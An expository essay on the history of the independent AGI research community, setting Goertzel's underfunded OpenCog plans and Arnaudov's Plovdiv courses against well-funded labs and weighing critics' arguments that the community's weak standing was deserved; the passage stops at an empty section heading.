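# Resource inequality between independent AGI researchers and well-funded academic and industrial labs

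## The AGI community and its place outside mainstream AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can handle a wide range of tasks and settings, usually at human level or above. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one task or a small set of tasks. A standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but was built only to play chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, now say they intend to build AGI. In the early 2000s, most AI researchers avoided the subject, and the few who worked on it openly eventually founded their own conference and journal.

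Some members of that small community later argued that they had the ideas needed to build AGI, but that a shortage of money, computers and people kept them from building it and from getting credit for their work. Others think the community got roughly the support it deserved, or that no small team could have succeeded. Judging between these views requires knowing who the members were and how they ended up outside mainstream AI.

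### What they were trying to build

Researchers have never agreed on how general an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to be. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum point out in their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that a system can be general without being very sophisticated, although most people who use the term have a highly capable machine in mind. The computer scientist Pei Wang, one of the community's founders, describes several competing definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that Wang still updates. One common definition is a system that can solve the problems humans can solve, and people who hold it tend to see large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, as the right path. In 2007, Wang and Ben Goertzel, the community's main organiser, instead used the term for a system with the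 potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". A program that learns sensibly from scant experience, but does nothing yet that anyone would pay for, is real progress by Wang and Goertzel's definition but very little by the more common one.

Goertzel gave an example on The Jim Rutt Show podcast (*Transcript of Currents 072*). AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from examples and did poorly on unusually floppy proteins, so someone had to supply new data or change the algorithm. A human expert on folding would improvise when faced with floppy proteins, or even with molecules from another planet. Goertzel wanted machines that could improvise in the same way.

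Many in the community tried to build AGI with a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind that combines parts such as memory, reasoning and learning. One example is ACT-R, which John Anderson leads at Carnegie Mellon University. It holds knowledge as a store of facts and a set of if-then rules. When several rules fit the situation, an equation scores each by its estimated benefit and the effort it requires, and the system fires the rule with the highest score. Other equations determine whether and how quickly the system can recall a fact, based on how often it has used that fact before. OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel leads, also combines many mental functions in one system.

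Others worked differently. Wang prefers to start from a single technique and extend it, and Wang's system, NARS, is a reasoning program that has to work with too little knowledge and computing time. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, and no computer can run it in full. These approaches need different resources. A theorist can make a lot of progress on paper, but someone who wants to connect a dozen mental faculties needs programmers to write each one. Testing whether the faculties work together also takes compute, the processing power used to train, run or experiment on AI systems.

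### Why most of the field had gone narrow

AI began with general ambitions. In 1955 John McCarthy and colleagues sought funding for a project on what they named artificial intelligence. They proposed to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks finds no lack of ambition in the proposal. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

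The ambitious early projects all fell short. According to Wang, researchers moved towards particular domains and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had realized how hard the original problem was. Fitzgerald and colleagues also attribute the change to technical difficulty, and add that narrower systems were more immediately useful in practice.

Buyers also favored narrow AI. A company that wants people to click on an advertisement knows exactly what to measure and has plenty of data, so it has little use for a program that improvises. Goertzel made this point on The Jim Rutt Show and said much the same about the US military and intelligence agencies, which wanted software that would follow doctrine. He has an interest in the argument, but the incentive is plausible, because a narrow project can show a better score within a year, while an unfinished general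 system may have no score to show.

By the 2000s, working on AGI could also hurt a researcher's reputation. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven interviewed several people who remember this for *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, said that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 the subject drew "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, recalled AGI as a dirty word. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, said the idea had seemed loony.

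The mainstream was not uniformly hostile to AGI. In the letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, Ng recalls helping to organise a workshop on building human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Wang describes events between about 2004 and 2007 at which well-known AI researchers called for a return to the field's original goal. An established researcher could raise the subject at a workshop and then return to other work, which was much safer than building a career on it.

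### A name, a conference and a journal

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel knows of was unconnected to the AGI community and appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 University of Maryland paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He used the phrase for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain and could take over nearly any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence.

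The community arrived at the same term independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recounts editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg, who had earlier worked for Goertzel, proposed *Artificial General Intelligence*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but the editors disliked calling other people's systems weak, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. The new term also echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for general intelligence. Legg later told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind when he proposed the phrase, and that he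 meant it more as the name of a field of study than of a machine. The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2006 according to Wang.

Goertzel said in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, that one main aim of building a community was to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects. In 2005 Goertzel asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, to help raise funds for AGI research. Klein struggled to interest investors and decided that the two of them should first raise the profile of AGI in general, which led them to plan a conference.

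The AGI conferences began with a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, which about 40 researchers attended. Goertzel and Klein charged no fee, so that the right people would come, and paid for the workshop from their own limited savings, with Klein covering most of the cost. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the workshop revealed how many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests", and in some cases whole research projects, which they kept quiet for fear of harming their reputations.

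The first full AGI conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and the series has run every year since. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* started in 2009 under Wang, and the group also set up an AGI Society. Wang says the separate institutions were needed because mainstream AI did not widely accept that researchers should study intelligence as a whole. Goertzel also wanted a meeting that favoured no single approach, because earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one method.

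The founders of the AGI community sought contact with mainstream AI researchers. They advertised to members of the main American AI association, invited sympathetic outsiders to give keynote speeches, and published a joint paper in the association's magazine with co-authors from firms such as IBM. Persuading academics to publish in the community's own journal was harder. At the time of the Muehlhauser interview, the journal was not in the Science Citation Index, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, so an academic who sent a good paper there might get no credit for it at work. Goertzel thought this was an important problem to fix, and said that Wang had chosen to publish a few strong papers rather than many.

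Most of this history comes from Goertzel and Wang, who had strong reasons to remember the mainstream as closed. Legg, Sutskever and Ng support their main point, that working openly on AGI carried a stigma.

### Who counts as independent

An independent AGI researcher is someone who works on AGI without a research post or steady research funding from a university, a government or a large company. The AGI community has always included more than independent researchers. Wang works on NARS at Temple University. John Laird leads Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures, at the University of Michigan. Paul Rosenbloom, who once helped lead Soar, built a later architecture called Sigma at the University of Southern California.

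A university post paid a salary but did not guarantee support for AGI work. Some of the researchers Goertzel met in 2006 seem to have been professors who had to hide their interest in AGI, and so could hardly apply for grants or recruit doctoral students to pursue it. Other university projects had more support. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in nine of the projects they examined, including Soar and Sigma, mostly through basic-research funding from bodies such as the US defence research agency DARPA. Cognitive architecture was a respectable subject with its own funders, at least when researchers presented it as the study of human cognition.

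Goertzel does not fit neatly into either category. At the time of the Muehlhauser interview, he was chief scientist of a financial prediction firm, chaired two small technology companies, and held a research professorship at Xiamen University in China. These positions did not amount to steady funding for AGI. "Independent" therefore describes how a researcher's AGI work is funded more than it describes their credentials.

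### A count of the field in 2020

The best surveys of the whole population come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to civilisation. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was a first attempt to list every active AGI project, and found 45 in 30 countries. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise between June and September 2020. They searched the community's journal and conference proceedings, Google Scholar, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers. They counted a project as active if it had published any visible update, even a blog post, since the start of 2018. They excluded work that used only deep learning, the neural-network method behind most recent AI, unless its developers explicitly said they were aiming at AGI.

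They found 72 active projects in 37 countries. Most were very small:

| Size class | Full-time staff (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 30 |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 23 |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 13 |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 |

Nearly three-quarters of the projects fell in the two smallest size classes. The smallest projects were hobbies that one person worked on less than full-time, while the largest had over 100 full-time staff. The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. So in 2020 academia did have big budgets for something like AGI, but they went to neuroscience rather than to the designs presented at AGI conferences.

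Of the 72 projects, 39 belonged at least partly to private companies, another 15 were based in academic institutions, and seven had no institution. The list included 39 projects for the first time in 2020. Of these new projects, 29 were in private companies, but 37 fell into the two smallest size classes. Many of these firms consisted of a founder and a few colleagues, who may have been as short of money as any hobbyist.

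The rise from 45 projects to 72 is weak evidence of growth, because Fitzgerald and colleagues, using better search methods in 2020, identified at least 70 projects that had been active in 2017. The number of academic projects did fall, from 21 to 15 in three years, mainly because project leaders moved to other work or retired. A project that depends on one professor can end this way even if its ideas are good.

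The survey used only public information and searched mainly in English, so it treats its count of 72 projects as a minimum. It measured size mostly by staff, with some allowance for publications, funding and other signs, and it describes size as an imperfect guide to what a project can do. It did not compile budgets or computing power, which projects often keep private. The figures show that the field is very unequal, but they cannot show that the small projects would have done better with more resources.

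### What the argument is about

Four kinds of resource come up repeatedly. Money is the most obvious, and it buys much of the rest. Compute limits which experiments a team can run. Students and staff write the code and continue a project after its founder loses interest. Travel and publication determine whether anyone hears about the work. A researcher who cannot afford to attend conferences, or who publishes in venues that universities do not count, has trouble attracting money, compute, and students and staff.

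People draw four different conclusions from the shortage:

- Goertzel and some others in the community say that workable designs for AGI already existed and that nobody paid for enough people and machines to finish them.
- Critics reply that the community earned its weak standing by promising a great deal and showing too little.
- Researchers who credit scaling, the improvement of AI by using more compute, more data and larger models, think that progress needs resources beyond any small team, however good its ideas.
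- Others maintain that new ideas still matter more than budgets, so a small group can find what a rich laboratory has missed.

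## The view that workable AGI designs were starved of money

People who say that AGI research was starved of money usually claim that a workable design already existed, that money was the main thing it lacked, and that credit for the ideas later went to people with bigger budgets. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A team with a sound design and plenty of money might still fail through bad management, and a researcher can lose credit to a richer rival when neither of them knows how to build AGI. Goertzel has argued mainly about designs and money. The complaint about credit comes from Todor Arnaudov, a Bulgarian software engineer who taught two early university courses on AGI and has blogged about the subject for years.

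### Goertzel's $25 million plan

In October 2010 Goertzel and his co-authors finished drafting a 900-page book about CogPrime, the cognitive architecture that the OpenCog project was building. Goertzel had been refining the design since about 1996 and believed that it would lead to human-level AGI on the computers of the day, although he acknowledged that he could be wrong or deluding himself. He roughly estimated that programmers had already implemented about 40 percent of the design. The project had a software framework, capable people and plenty of willing advisers, he said, but it lacked proper funding, and he went on to estimate how much it would need.

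The money was to pay for an "AGI toddler", a robot or a character in a virtual world that could learn and play somewhat as a small child does. The last chapter of the book describes how the system would respond if someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. Goertzel planned to teach and study the toddler, and then to develop it into something closer to an adult mind or join it to narrow AI programs. He listed the smallest team that he thought could make reasonably fast progress:

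| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 |
| Programmers to make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines | 5 |
| Robotics team | 5 |
| Virtual-world team | 5 |
| System administrator, two testers, project manager, head of documentation | 5 |
| Goertzel, his longtime partner Cassio Pennachin, and a business manager | 3 |
| **Total** | **33** |

Goertzel assumed an average cost of about $130,000 per person per year, including overheads, in an American city cheaper than Silicon Valley. For 33 people that comes to $4.3 million a year. He rounded this up to $5 million to cover powerful hardware and a nice office, and multiplied by five years to get $25 million. He expected to need $35 million in Silicon Valley. The same work might cost $13 million in Brazil or China, or $10 million if he hired more local staff.

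The rounding left about $0.7 million a year for the computers and the office together, so hardware could take at most 14 percent of the budget. Goertzel evidently thought the shortage was of people, not compute. He wanted about half the team to have experience with OpenCog or its predecessor, since newcomers would lose too much time learning the system. Some people with that experience had moved on to other jobs, but he was confident that they would return to a well-funded project. If CogPrime had turned out to need far more computing than he expected, $25 million would have been too little, however good the programmers were.

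OpenCog had some support in 2010. Goertzel had nearly secured two years of pay for a handful of full-time staff, some graduate students at Xiamen University were using the software to control robots, and his company Novamente paid for improvements that its commercial projects required. Programmers had written 40 percent of CogPrime, but they had largely chosen the parts that were useful for Novamente's projects. Goertzel would have chosen different parts as a foundation for AGI.

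This seems to me the most convincing part of the case. A small budget slows a project, but contract work also changes what the project builds. Clients pay for components that are useful separately, while a cognitive architecture is meant to have components that help one another.

### A demonstration that needed the money it was meant to raise

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could afford to put in $10 million or $25 million. Many respected the project and would have funded it if they had been confident that it would succeed, but he described several obstacles to that confidence. An investor who asked an AI professor at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. One who read Kurzweil, usually considered a radical optimist, would find a predicted date of 2029 and might decide to wait until 2025 to think about it. Nobody was going to read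 a 900-page book before investing, and even the book made a careful qualitative argument without proving that the system would work. The short conference papers left out too much for a serious evaluation.

Goertzel concluded that, barring luck, OpenCog needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that people would take AGI as seriously as they took spaceflight after the Soviet satellite. But building it would take serious money, which would come only after the demonstration had succeeded. He called this a familiar chicken-and-egg problem. He and Klein had met an earlier version of it in 2005, when they failed to interest investors and organised a conference instead.

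The problem is worse for a design like CogPrime than for most software. Goertzel remarked that 40 percent of a brain does not give you 40 percent of what a brain can do. If that is right, a half-built CogPrime could look so unimpressive that an outsider would have no good way to tell it from a design that will never work. This argument is a reason for patience, but it also means that years of modest results can never count against the design.

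Goertzel thought a toddler-level AGI could take three to eight years, but that even in the slow case a full team would show dramatic progress within three to five. At $5 million a year, an investor could have tested that prediction for $15 million to $25 million. That is a lot to spend on one unproven design, but very little compared with what investors later spent on AI.

### Whether the design would have worked

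Goertzel's argument for CogPrime was roughly that existing computer science and narrow AI gave good reason to think each part would work, and that if all the parts worked more or less as expected, the whole system should reach human-level AGI. He conceded that several research problems remained, each about the size of a doctoral thesis, but he trusted his experience to distinguish these from hopeless ones.

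Confidence in each part of a design does not justify confidence in the whole. If a design has ten essential parts, each with an independent 90 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 35 percent (0.9^10). The parts must also work together, which is a further assumption and arguably the hardest one. A defender could fairly answer that not every part has to work on the first attempt, because a paid team would repair or replace whatever failed. But then the money would be paying for research with an uncertain outcome, whereas Goertzel's word "recipe" implies a more certain one.

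*From here to AGI*, by Goertzel and Yu, describes the field's complex architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". This would be expected if the projects were short of money, but without adequate tests, the claim that the designs would have worked remains a conjecture.

Goertzel's 2010 plan had a partial precedent in his company Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001, larger than the one he later asked for. He valued Webmind's prototypes for their positive lessons and for showing him what not to do. Webmind shows that a team of about the right size was not enough the first time, but not that the later plan would have failed, because by 2010 Goertzel had a more mature design and faster computers.

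### The forecasts

In 2011 the roadmap on OpenCog's website scheduled "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019–2021. Those years passed without it. An attempt to raise money had failed in 2016, and in 2020 Goertzel blamed a lack of funding.

For the October 2010 plan, this is a fair answer, because Goertzel's promise of a toddler-level AI depended on a budget he did not get. But a forecast that depends on funding can't be tested until the money arrives, so it doesn't earn much credit either. Goertzel has continued to make forecasts. The Stiles-Nicholson Brain Institute at Florida Atlantic University lists his 2023 talk "AGI is 5 Years Away!", and around May 2026 he gave an even shorter estimate.

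| Made in | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | AGI toddler after about five years of full funding | About 2015, had funding begun at once |
| 2011 | Full human-level AGI, on OpenCog's roadmap | 2019–2021 |
| 2023 | AGI in five years | 2028 |
| 2026 | Human-level AGI possibly in 12–18 months, but easily 36–48 | 2027, or 2029–2030 |

The 2026 estimate is for AGI from any source, so it could come true without being evidence for or against CogPrime. The earlier dates are better evidence about OpenCog, and they suggest at least that its planners were too optimistic about either the engineering or the fundraising.

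### A lone researcher in Plovdiv

Arnaudov worked on a far smaller scale. In spring 2010 he was 25 and trying to start a private company for AGI research. He had two degrees from Plovdiv University and had done an internship in computational linguistics at Wolverhampton. He had proposed a course on AGI to Plovdiv in December 2009, and it began the following April.

The syllabus in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Arnaudov, 2010) runs from information theory and machine learning through brain anatomy and child psychology to several theories of general intelligence. These include Hutter's mathematical definition, the inventor Jeff Hawkins's work on the cortex, and Arnaudov's own theory, in which a mind is a hierarchy of simulators that predict the next sensory input. A second course ran from January to March 2011. It gave more weight to the theories and had little time left for other researchers'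 projects, according to *Mathematical Theory of Intelligence* (Arnaudov, 2011).

Arnaudov had almost no funding for this work, and recalls that the first course had none beyond the university's usual "symbolic honorarium" for teaching (Arnaudov, 2018). The courses are good evidence that a person without a grant could assemble and teach a wide-ranging introduction to AGI, but not that such a person could build an AGI.

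Arnaudov did not originally blame money. In a 2009 magazine interview, which Arnaudov (2018) reproduces in English, he named time as the biggest obstacle and said that existing computing power would be enough once researchers understood how to make AGI. He hoped for at least basic models in less than ten years. When he posted his 2010 syllabus, Boris Kazachenko, another independent researcher whose theory was on it, commented that lack of funding was not a major problem for AI, since Einstein had not needed to be paid to work on relativity. Kazachenko had worked for years without funding or collaborators, and was offering prizes of $100 to $100,000 from his own investment gains for ideas that improved his theory. Arnaudov agreed that money could not fix a mistaken method, but thought it would help researchers run simulations of draft theories, which would cost far less than designing a new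 processor.

By December 2012 he was more alarmed. In a post titled "AGI Researchers: Unite!", which appears alongside Arnaudov's *Five Principles of Developmental Robotics* (2012), he wrote that he could see no conceptual or technological reason why thinking machines did not already exist. He urged independent researchers to join forces at once. Otherwise, he warned, rich institutions funded by taxpayers, DARPA and large companies would build them first, and "we will stay marginalized and get forgotten". His main example was IIT, an Italian institute which he thought had the right research direction, the best equipment and plenty of staff.

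In the same post, Arnaudov named his own distractions as one reason AGI did not exist yet, and predicted crucial breakthroughs within a few years at worst. In July 2019, he showed a prototype, based on Kazachenko's work, that divided images into regions, and said he was looking for partners and co-founders (Arnaudov, 2019). The prototype was far from a thinking machine, but it was about what one would expect from somebody with no team and many other projects, so it is little evidence of whether his theory was right.

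Arnaudov also changed his view of what a researcher needed. In 2009 he had expected the available machines to be enough, but in September 2018, struck by how quickly deep learning was advancing, he told his readers and himself to "get the best computers and colleagues you can".

### Who came first, and who got the credit

In posts from 2018 and 2019, Arnaudov repeatedly compared his own work with similar programmes announced by rich universities. When Stanford launched a multidisciplinary initiative on human-centred AI, he pointed out that he had taught an interdisciplinary course eight years earlier, without Stanford's location, students or staff. He made the same comparison with an AGI course at MIT, and in 2019 he contrasted the "practically zero funding" of his Plovdiv course with MIT's new billion-dollar computing college.

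Arnaudov's 2010 course in Plovdiv did come before MIT's course called Artificial General Intelligence, which was taught in January 2018 with guest lectures such as Josh Tenenbaum's *Building machines that see, learn, and think like people* (2018). His claim to have taught the world's first such course is less certain. In 2010 he wrote only that it seemed to be "one of the first worldwide, if not the first". He knew of a 2009 summer school in Xiamen that Goertzel and colleagues had run, but discounted it because he thought its programme lacked significant parts, such as Hawkins's theory. Goertzel replied that the school had covered a variety of perspectives and included lectures on neuroscience. Whether Plovdiv came first therefore depends on what counts as a course and how much it has to cover. Old university catalogues could show whether anyone else taught something comparable before April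 2010.

Even if Arnaudov's course clearly came first, that would not show that MIT or Stanford borrowed from it. He taught in Bulgarian, and most of his slides were in Bulgarian too. When a member of the AGI mailing list suggested streaming the course online and opening it to collaboration, Arnaudov replied that materials were already online, but that he preferred "keeping the authorship" for himself until he had a team. That was understandable for someone worried about credit, but it probably made the course harder to notice.

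In two posts from December 2012, Arnaudov compared his teenage writings of 2003 and 2004 with later academic papers. One paper explained musical beauty through the compression of information. For comparison, he quoted his 2003 passage on why people enjoy dancing, where he wrote that rhythm lets a listener predict what comes next in the music. The other paper, by the roboticist Alexander Stoytchev, set out five principles for robots that learn as children do. One of them, the verification principle, roughly requires a robot to be able to check its own knowledge. Arnaudov matched it with his definition of truth as agreement between what a mind already holds and what it later perceives.

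Arnaudov says he is not alleging plagiarism. He attributes the difference in recognition to social position, money, peers, and access to literature and conferences. He says a paper that appeared in no journal or conference might as well not exist. He also mentions that he was 18 or 19 and published in Bulgarian in a non-academic online magazine, which are obstacles that money would not have removed.

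Arnaudov says that archived copies of the old Geocities website preserve his writings, which would establish when he published them. A reader of Bulgarian who knows the field would then have to judge whether the passages contain the same ideas or only share a theme, because vague statements about prediction and learning can match many later papers.

The comparison would also have to include earlier work, and Arnaudov's own posts about that work weaken his case. He acknowledges that Stoytchev took the verification principle from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who had published it in 2001. Arnaudov also did not know about William Bialek and Naftali Tishby's work on prediction until another AGI researcher, Eray Özkural, told him about it in 2018. He dates that work to 2000–2001 and probably the late 1990s. He describes his younger self as a rebellious teenager who neither read nor cited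 the current literature. Poor access to journals explains some of that, and a university post would probably have helped. But a person who independently reaches an idea that others have already published has lost less credit than he thinks.

The record supports a modest version of Arnaudov's complaint, that he was early with an interdisciplinary AGI course and few people noticed. It does not show that richer researchers received credit for his discoveries.

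### Goertzel's argument in 2026

Around May 2026 Goertzel restated his case in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, an appeal for a new organisation for open, beneficial AGI. He argues that the big laboratories relied on making transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, ever larger, and that this approach is nearing its limits. AI leaders now talk about better memory and new architectures, and he says he has been making this diagnosis for decades. He points to senior researchers who have left the big companies and to the Astera Institute, which has committed over $1 billion to AGI research and whose mission statement reads to him almost like a paraphrase of OpenCog's old arguments.

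If he is right about that, investors now accept something like his ideas but are funding other people, which is close to what Arnaudov feared in 2012. But similar mission statements are weak evidence, because many researchers have wanted better memory and reasoning without wanting CogPrime.

Goertzel's account of what is missing has also changed. In 2010 he wanted programmers, whereas in 2026 he is looking for experienced executives, researchers, people who can sell to regulated industries, and investors. He says that he and his colleagues at SingularityNET, an organisation he founded in 2017, have finally been building infrastructure that can run a design like his at scale. He still believes he knows how to build human-level AGI, but adds that scientific and technical knowledge "is not all it takes". This is a more modest position than his 2010 one, because it makes organisation and business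 skill separate requirements that money alone may not supply.

Goertzel's most testable claim is that the return on compute has flattened over the last two generations of models, so that ten times the training compute now yields roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks. To show flattening, he would need evidence that a tenfold increase used to yield more, but he does not say what the earlier return was. If every tenfold increase doubled performance, the return would be steady. Performance would grow as compute raised to the power of about 0.3, and a thousandfold increase would bring an eightfold gain. Many benchmarks also stop at 100 percent, so a model that already scores 60 cannot double its score however much it improves.

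The results that came out a few months later are awkward for him. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI. A week later the AGI Society, which Goertzel's own community had set up, compared the model with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives these scores among others:

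| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating tasks | 41.4% |

The ARC-AGI-3 score matters most here, because Goertzel has long said that mainstream AI cannot improvise in situations unlike its training. The model gets no instructions in words, so it has to explore, guess the goal and plan its actions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels. Within days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof,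 and Astra formalised and verified it. These developments make it hard to argue that the field has stalled.

Some details still lend Goertzel support. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9 percent when the testers used software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The model was the same size in both tests. The improvement came from better handling of memory, which is one of the things he says scaling does not provide. The scores on command-line work and automation also leave plenty of room for improvement. The AGI Society notes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 cautions that a perfect score would not prove that a system has AGI.

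The scores also don't measure how much of the improvement came from compute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research together with large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and alignment. Goertzel's ratio of ten to two could be roughly right if most gains came from better methods. But those methods came from a laboratory that could afford to try them on a very large scale, and they improved a kind of system that he had told investors was near its limit.

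## The view that the AGI community's weak standing was deserved

Funders and universities may have kept away from AGI because they correctly judged the work to be weak. If so, the community had little money because it had little to show, and its designs had faults that a bigger budget would not have fixed. Two people who knew the community well made parts of this case: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who went to the community's early conferences, and Linas Vepstas, who spent years writing code for OpenCog.

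### The people at AGI conferences

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, describes having lunch at one of the first AGI conferences with a man who led an AGI project at a major corporation. The man had plenty of computing power, better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, probably at least three times the pay, and apparently a staff under him. He was also a creationist. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone so wrong about the origin of natural intelligence could build an artificial one, and concluded that "there was no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project.

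Yudkowsky explained the quality of the field by who chose to enter it. In the earliest days, a first-rate scientist such as John McCarthy would attempt AGI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 the best people knew, and someone as able as Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, could see what was out of reach and made a career in mainstream AI instead. That left AGI mostly to people who had not understood the difficulty. Yudkowsky complained that nearly all of them started programming at once, without first looking for a theory precise enough to keep a self-improving system stable.

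In the same essay, however, Yudkowsky rated the average person at an AGI conference as "visibly one level up" from the average person at an ordinary AI conference. He thought AGI researchers fell short only of the biggest names in mainstream AI, and he allowed for exceptions even there.

If that rating is right, lack of ability cannot explain why AGI researchers had less support than ordinary AI researchers. The argument about difficulty could still hold, because a funder may sensibly prefer an average scientist with a manageable problem to a better one with a hopeless problem. But that objection is to the problem and would have applied to Norvig too if he had worked on it.

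The corporate project leader had the compute and salary that independent researchers wanted, but his project did not produce AGI. This counts against the claim that they mainly lacked money. If Yudkowsky judged him correctly, though, a large company had backed the wrong person, so support did not follow merit.

All this rests on the impressions of Yudkowsky, who was promoting a rival approach. Goertzel suggested in a comment under the essay that Yudkowsky might be overrating people who thought as he did. He added that nobody yet knew which talents AGI would require, and that he saw no reason why a creationist could not solve the engineering problems. The day before, the economist Robin Hanson had suggested that Yudkowsky's impressions might match people's reputations only because he used the same cues as everyone else. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a serious objection but saw no better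 measure.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether people who build systems and play with them might achieve something even if they never reach AGI. Yudkowsky answered that you can also learn something by taking an alarm clock apart. A grant committee could reasonably side with Aaronson, since useful research often misses its stated goal.

### Why joining modules did not work

Vepstas joined OpenCog around 2008, so his criticism is harder to attribute to rivalry. He made it on the project's mailing list, in a discussion that Rodriguez-Labra (2021) opened as *PhD locations for AGI*. By 2010 or 2012, Vepstas had built a system on his own that answered questions by linking language-processing modules to a reasoning system. One version used common-sense facts from OpenCyc, a public database. The design resembled IBM's Watson, the program that beat Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*,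 although IBM had more than 100 programmers working on Watson. Half a dozen universities had also built similar systems.

Vepstas recalled it as an exciting time because AGI seemed to have become a matter of engineering and extra resources. It seemed that researchers only had to connect the modules and supply the right reasoning system. Goertzel made a similar argument to investors in 2010.

Between about 2012 and 2014 Vepstas decided that it would not work, because the whole design depended on a brittle collection of facts that graduate students maintained by hand. He saw the same fault in the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. One of his examples was oil exploration, where a program had to know what a temperature of 180 degrees Fahrenheit means 3,000 metres down a borehole. Suppose a geologist writes a rule for that reading:

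1. The rule has exceptions. Drilling fluid cools the surrounding rock, so a reading soon after drilling is too low, and a broken sensor can give any reading at all. Each exception needs its own rule, which has further exceptions.
2. The geologist leaves out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Any person knows that a thermometer still lying in the truck is not measuring the borehole, but the program does not know it until somebody thinks of entering it.
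3. Rules can conflict. A thousand rules make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. Ten times as many rules therefore means about a hundred times as many possible conflicts, and nobody can check them all.
4. Errors spread. If 2 percent of the entries are wrong and an answer draws on 20 of them, about a third of answers will rest on at least one error (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). When one module misreads a sentence, the reasoning module then works faithfully from the misreading.
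5. People have to make the repairs by hand, and a correction in one place can upset other rules that relied on the old entry.

Money helps with checking a system's knowledge up to a point. Watson's programmers polished their system well enough to win a quiz, and Vepstas says the old expert systems worked "OK-ish". But the work of checking grows faster than the amount of knowledge, so hiring more people would not have extended the method to everything an adult knows. This is the best technical reason to doubt that a workable design existed and lacked only funding.

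This criticism applies to some designs more than others. Vepstas was careful not to speak for Goertzel, who intended CogPrime to learn from experience, somewhat as a toddler does. If that learning had worked, entries written by hand would have mattered much less.

Vepstas also described AGI as "strongly infested with cranks and crank writing". In physics, he said, someone with a formal education can mostly tell the cranks from the serious researchers, but in AGI this is much harder because no two researchers agree on the correct approach. He wondered how anyone could get funding in such conditions. In the same discussion, Goertzel said funders doubted AGI was achievable in a reasonable time and feared "bottomless research-dollar sinkholes".

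A funder who cannot tell good projects from bad ones might sensibly refuse both. If one proposal in twenty is sound and each costs $25 million, as Goertzel's did, the funder would have to spend $500 million on all twenty to be sure of funding the sound one. Refusing them all is then reasonable, even though it is unfair to the applicant with the sound proposal and is not evidence about the quality of that applicant's work.

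### A poor record of forecasts

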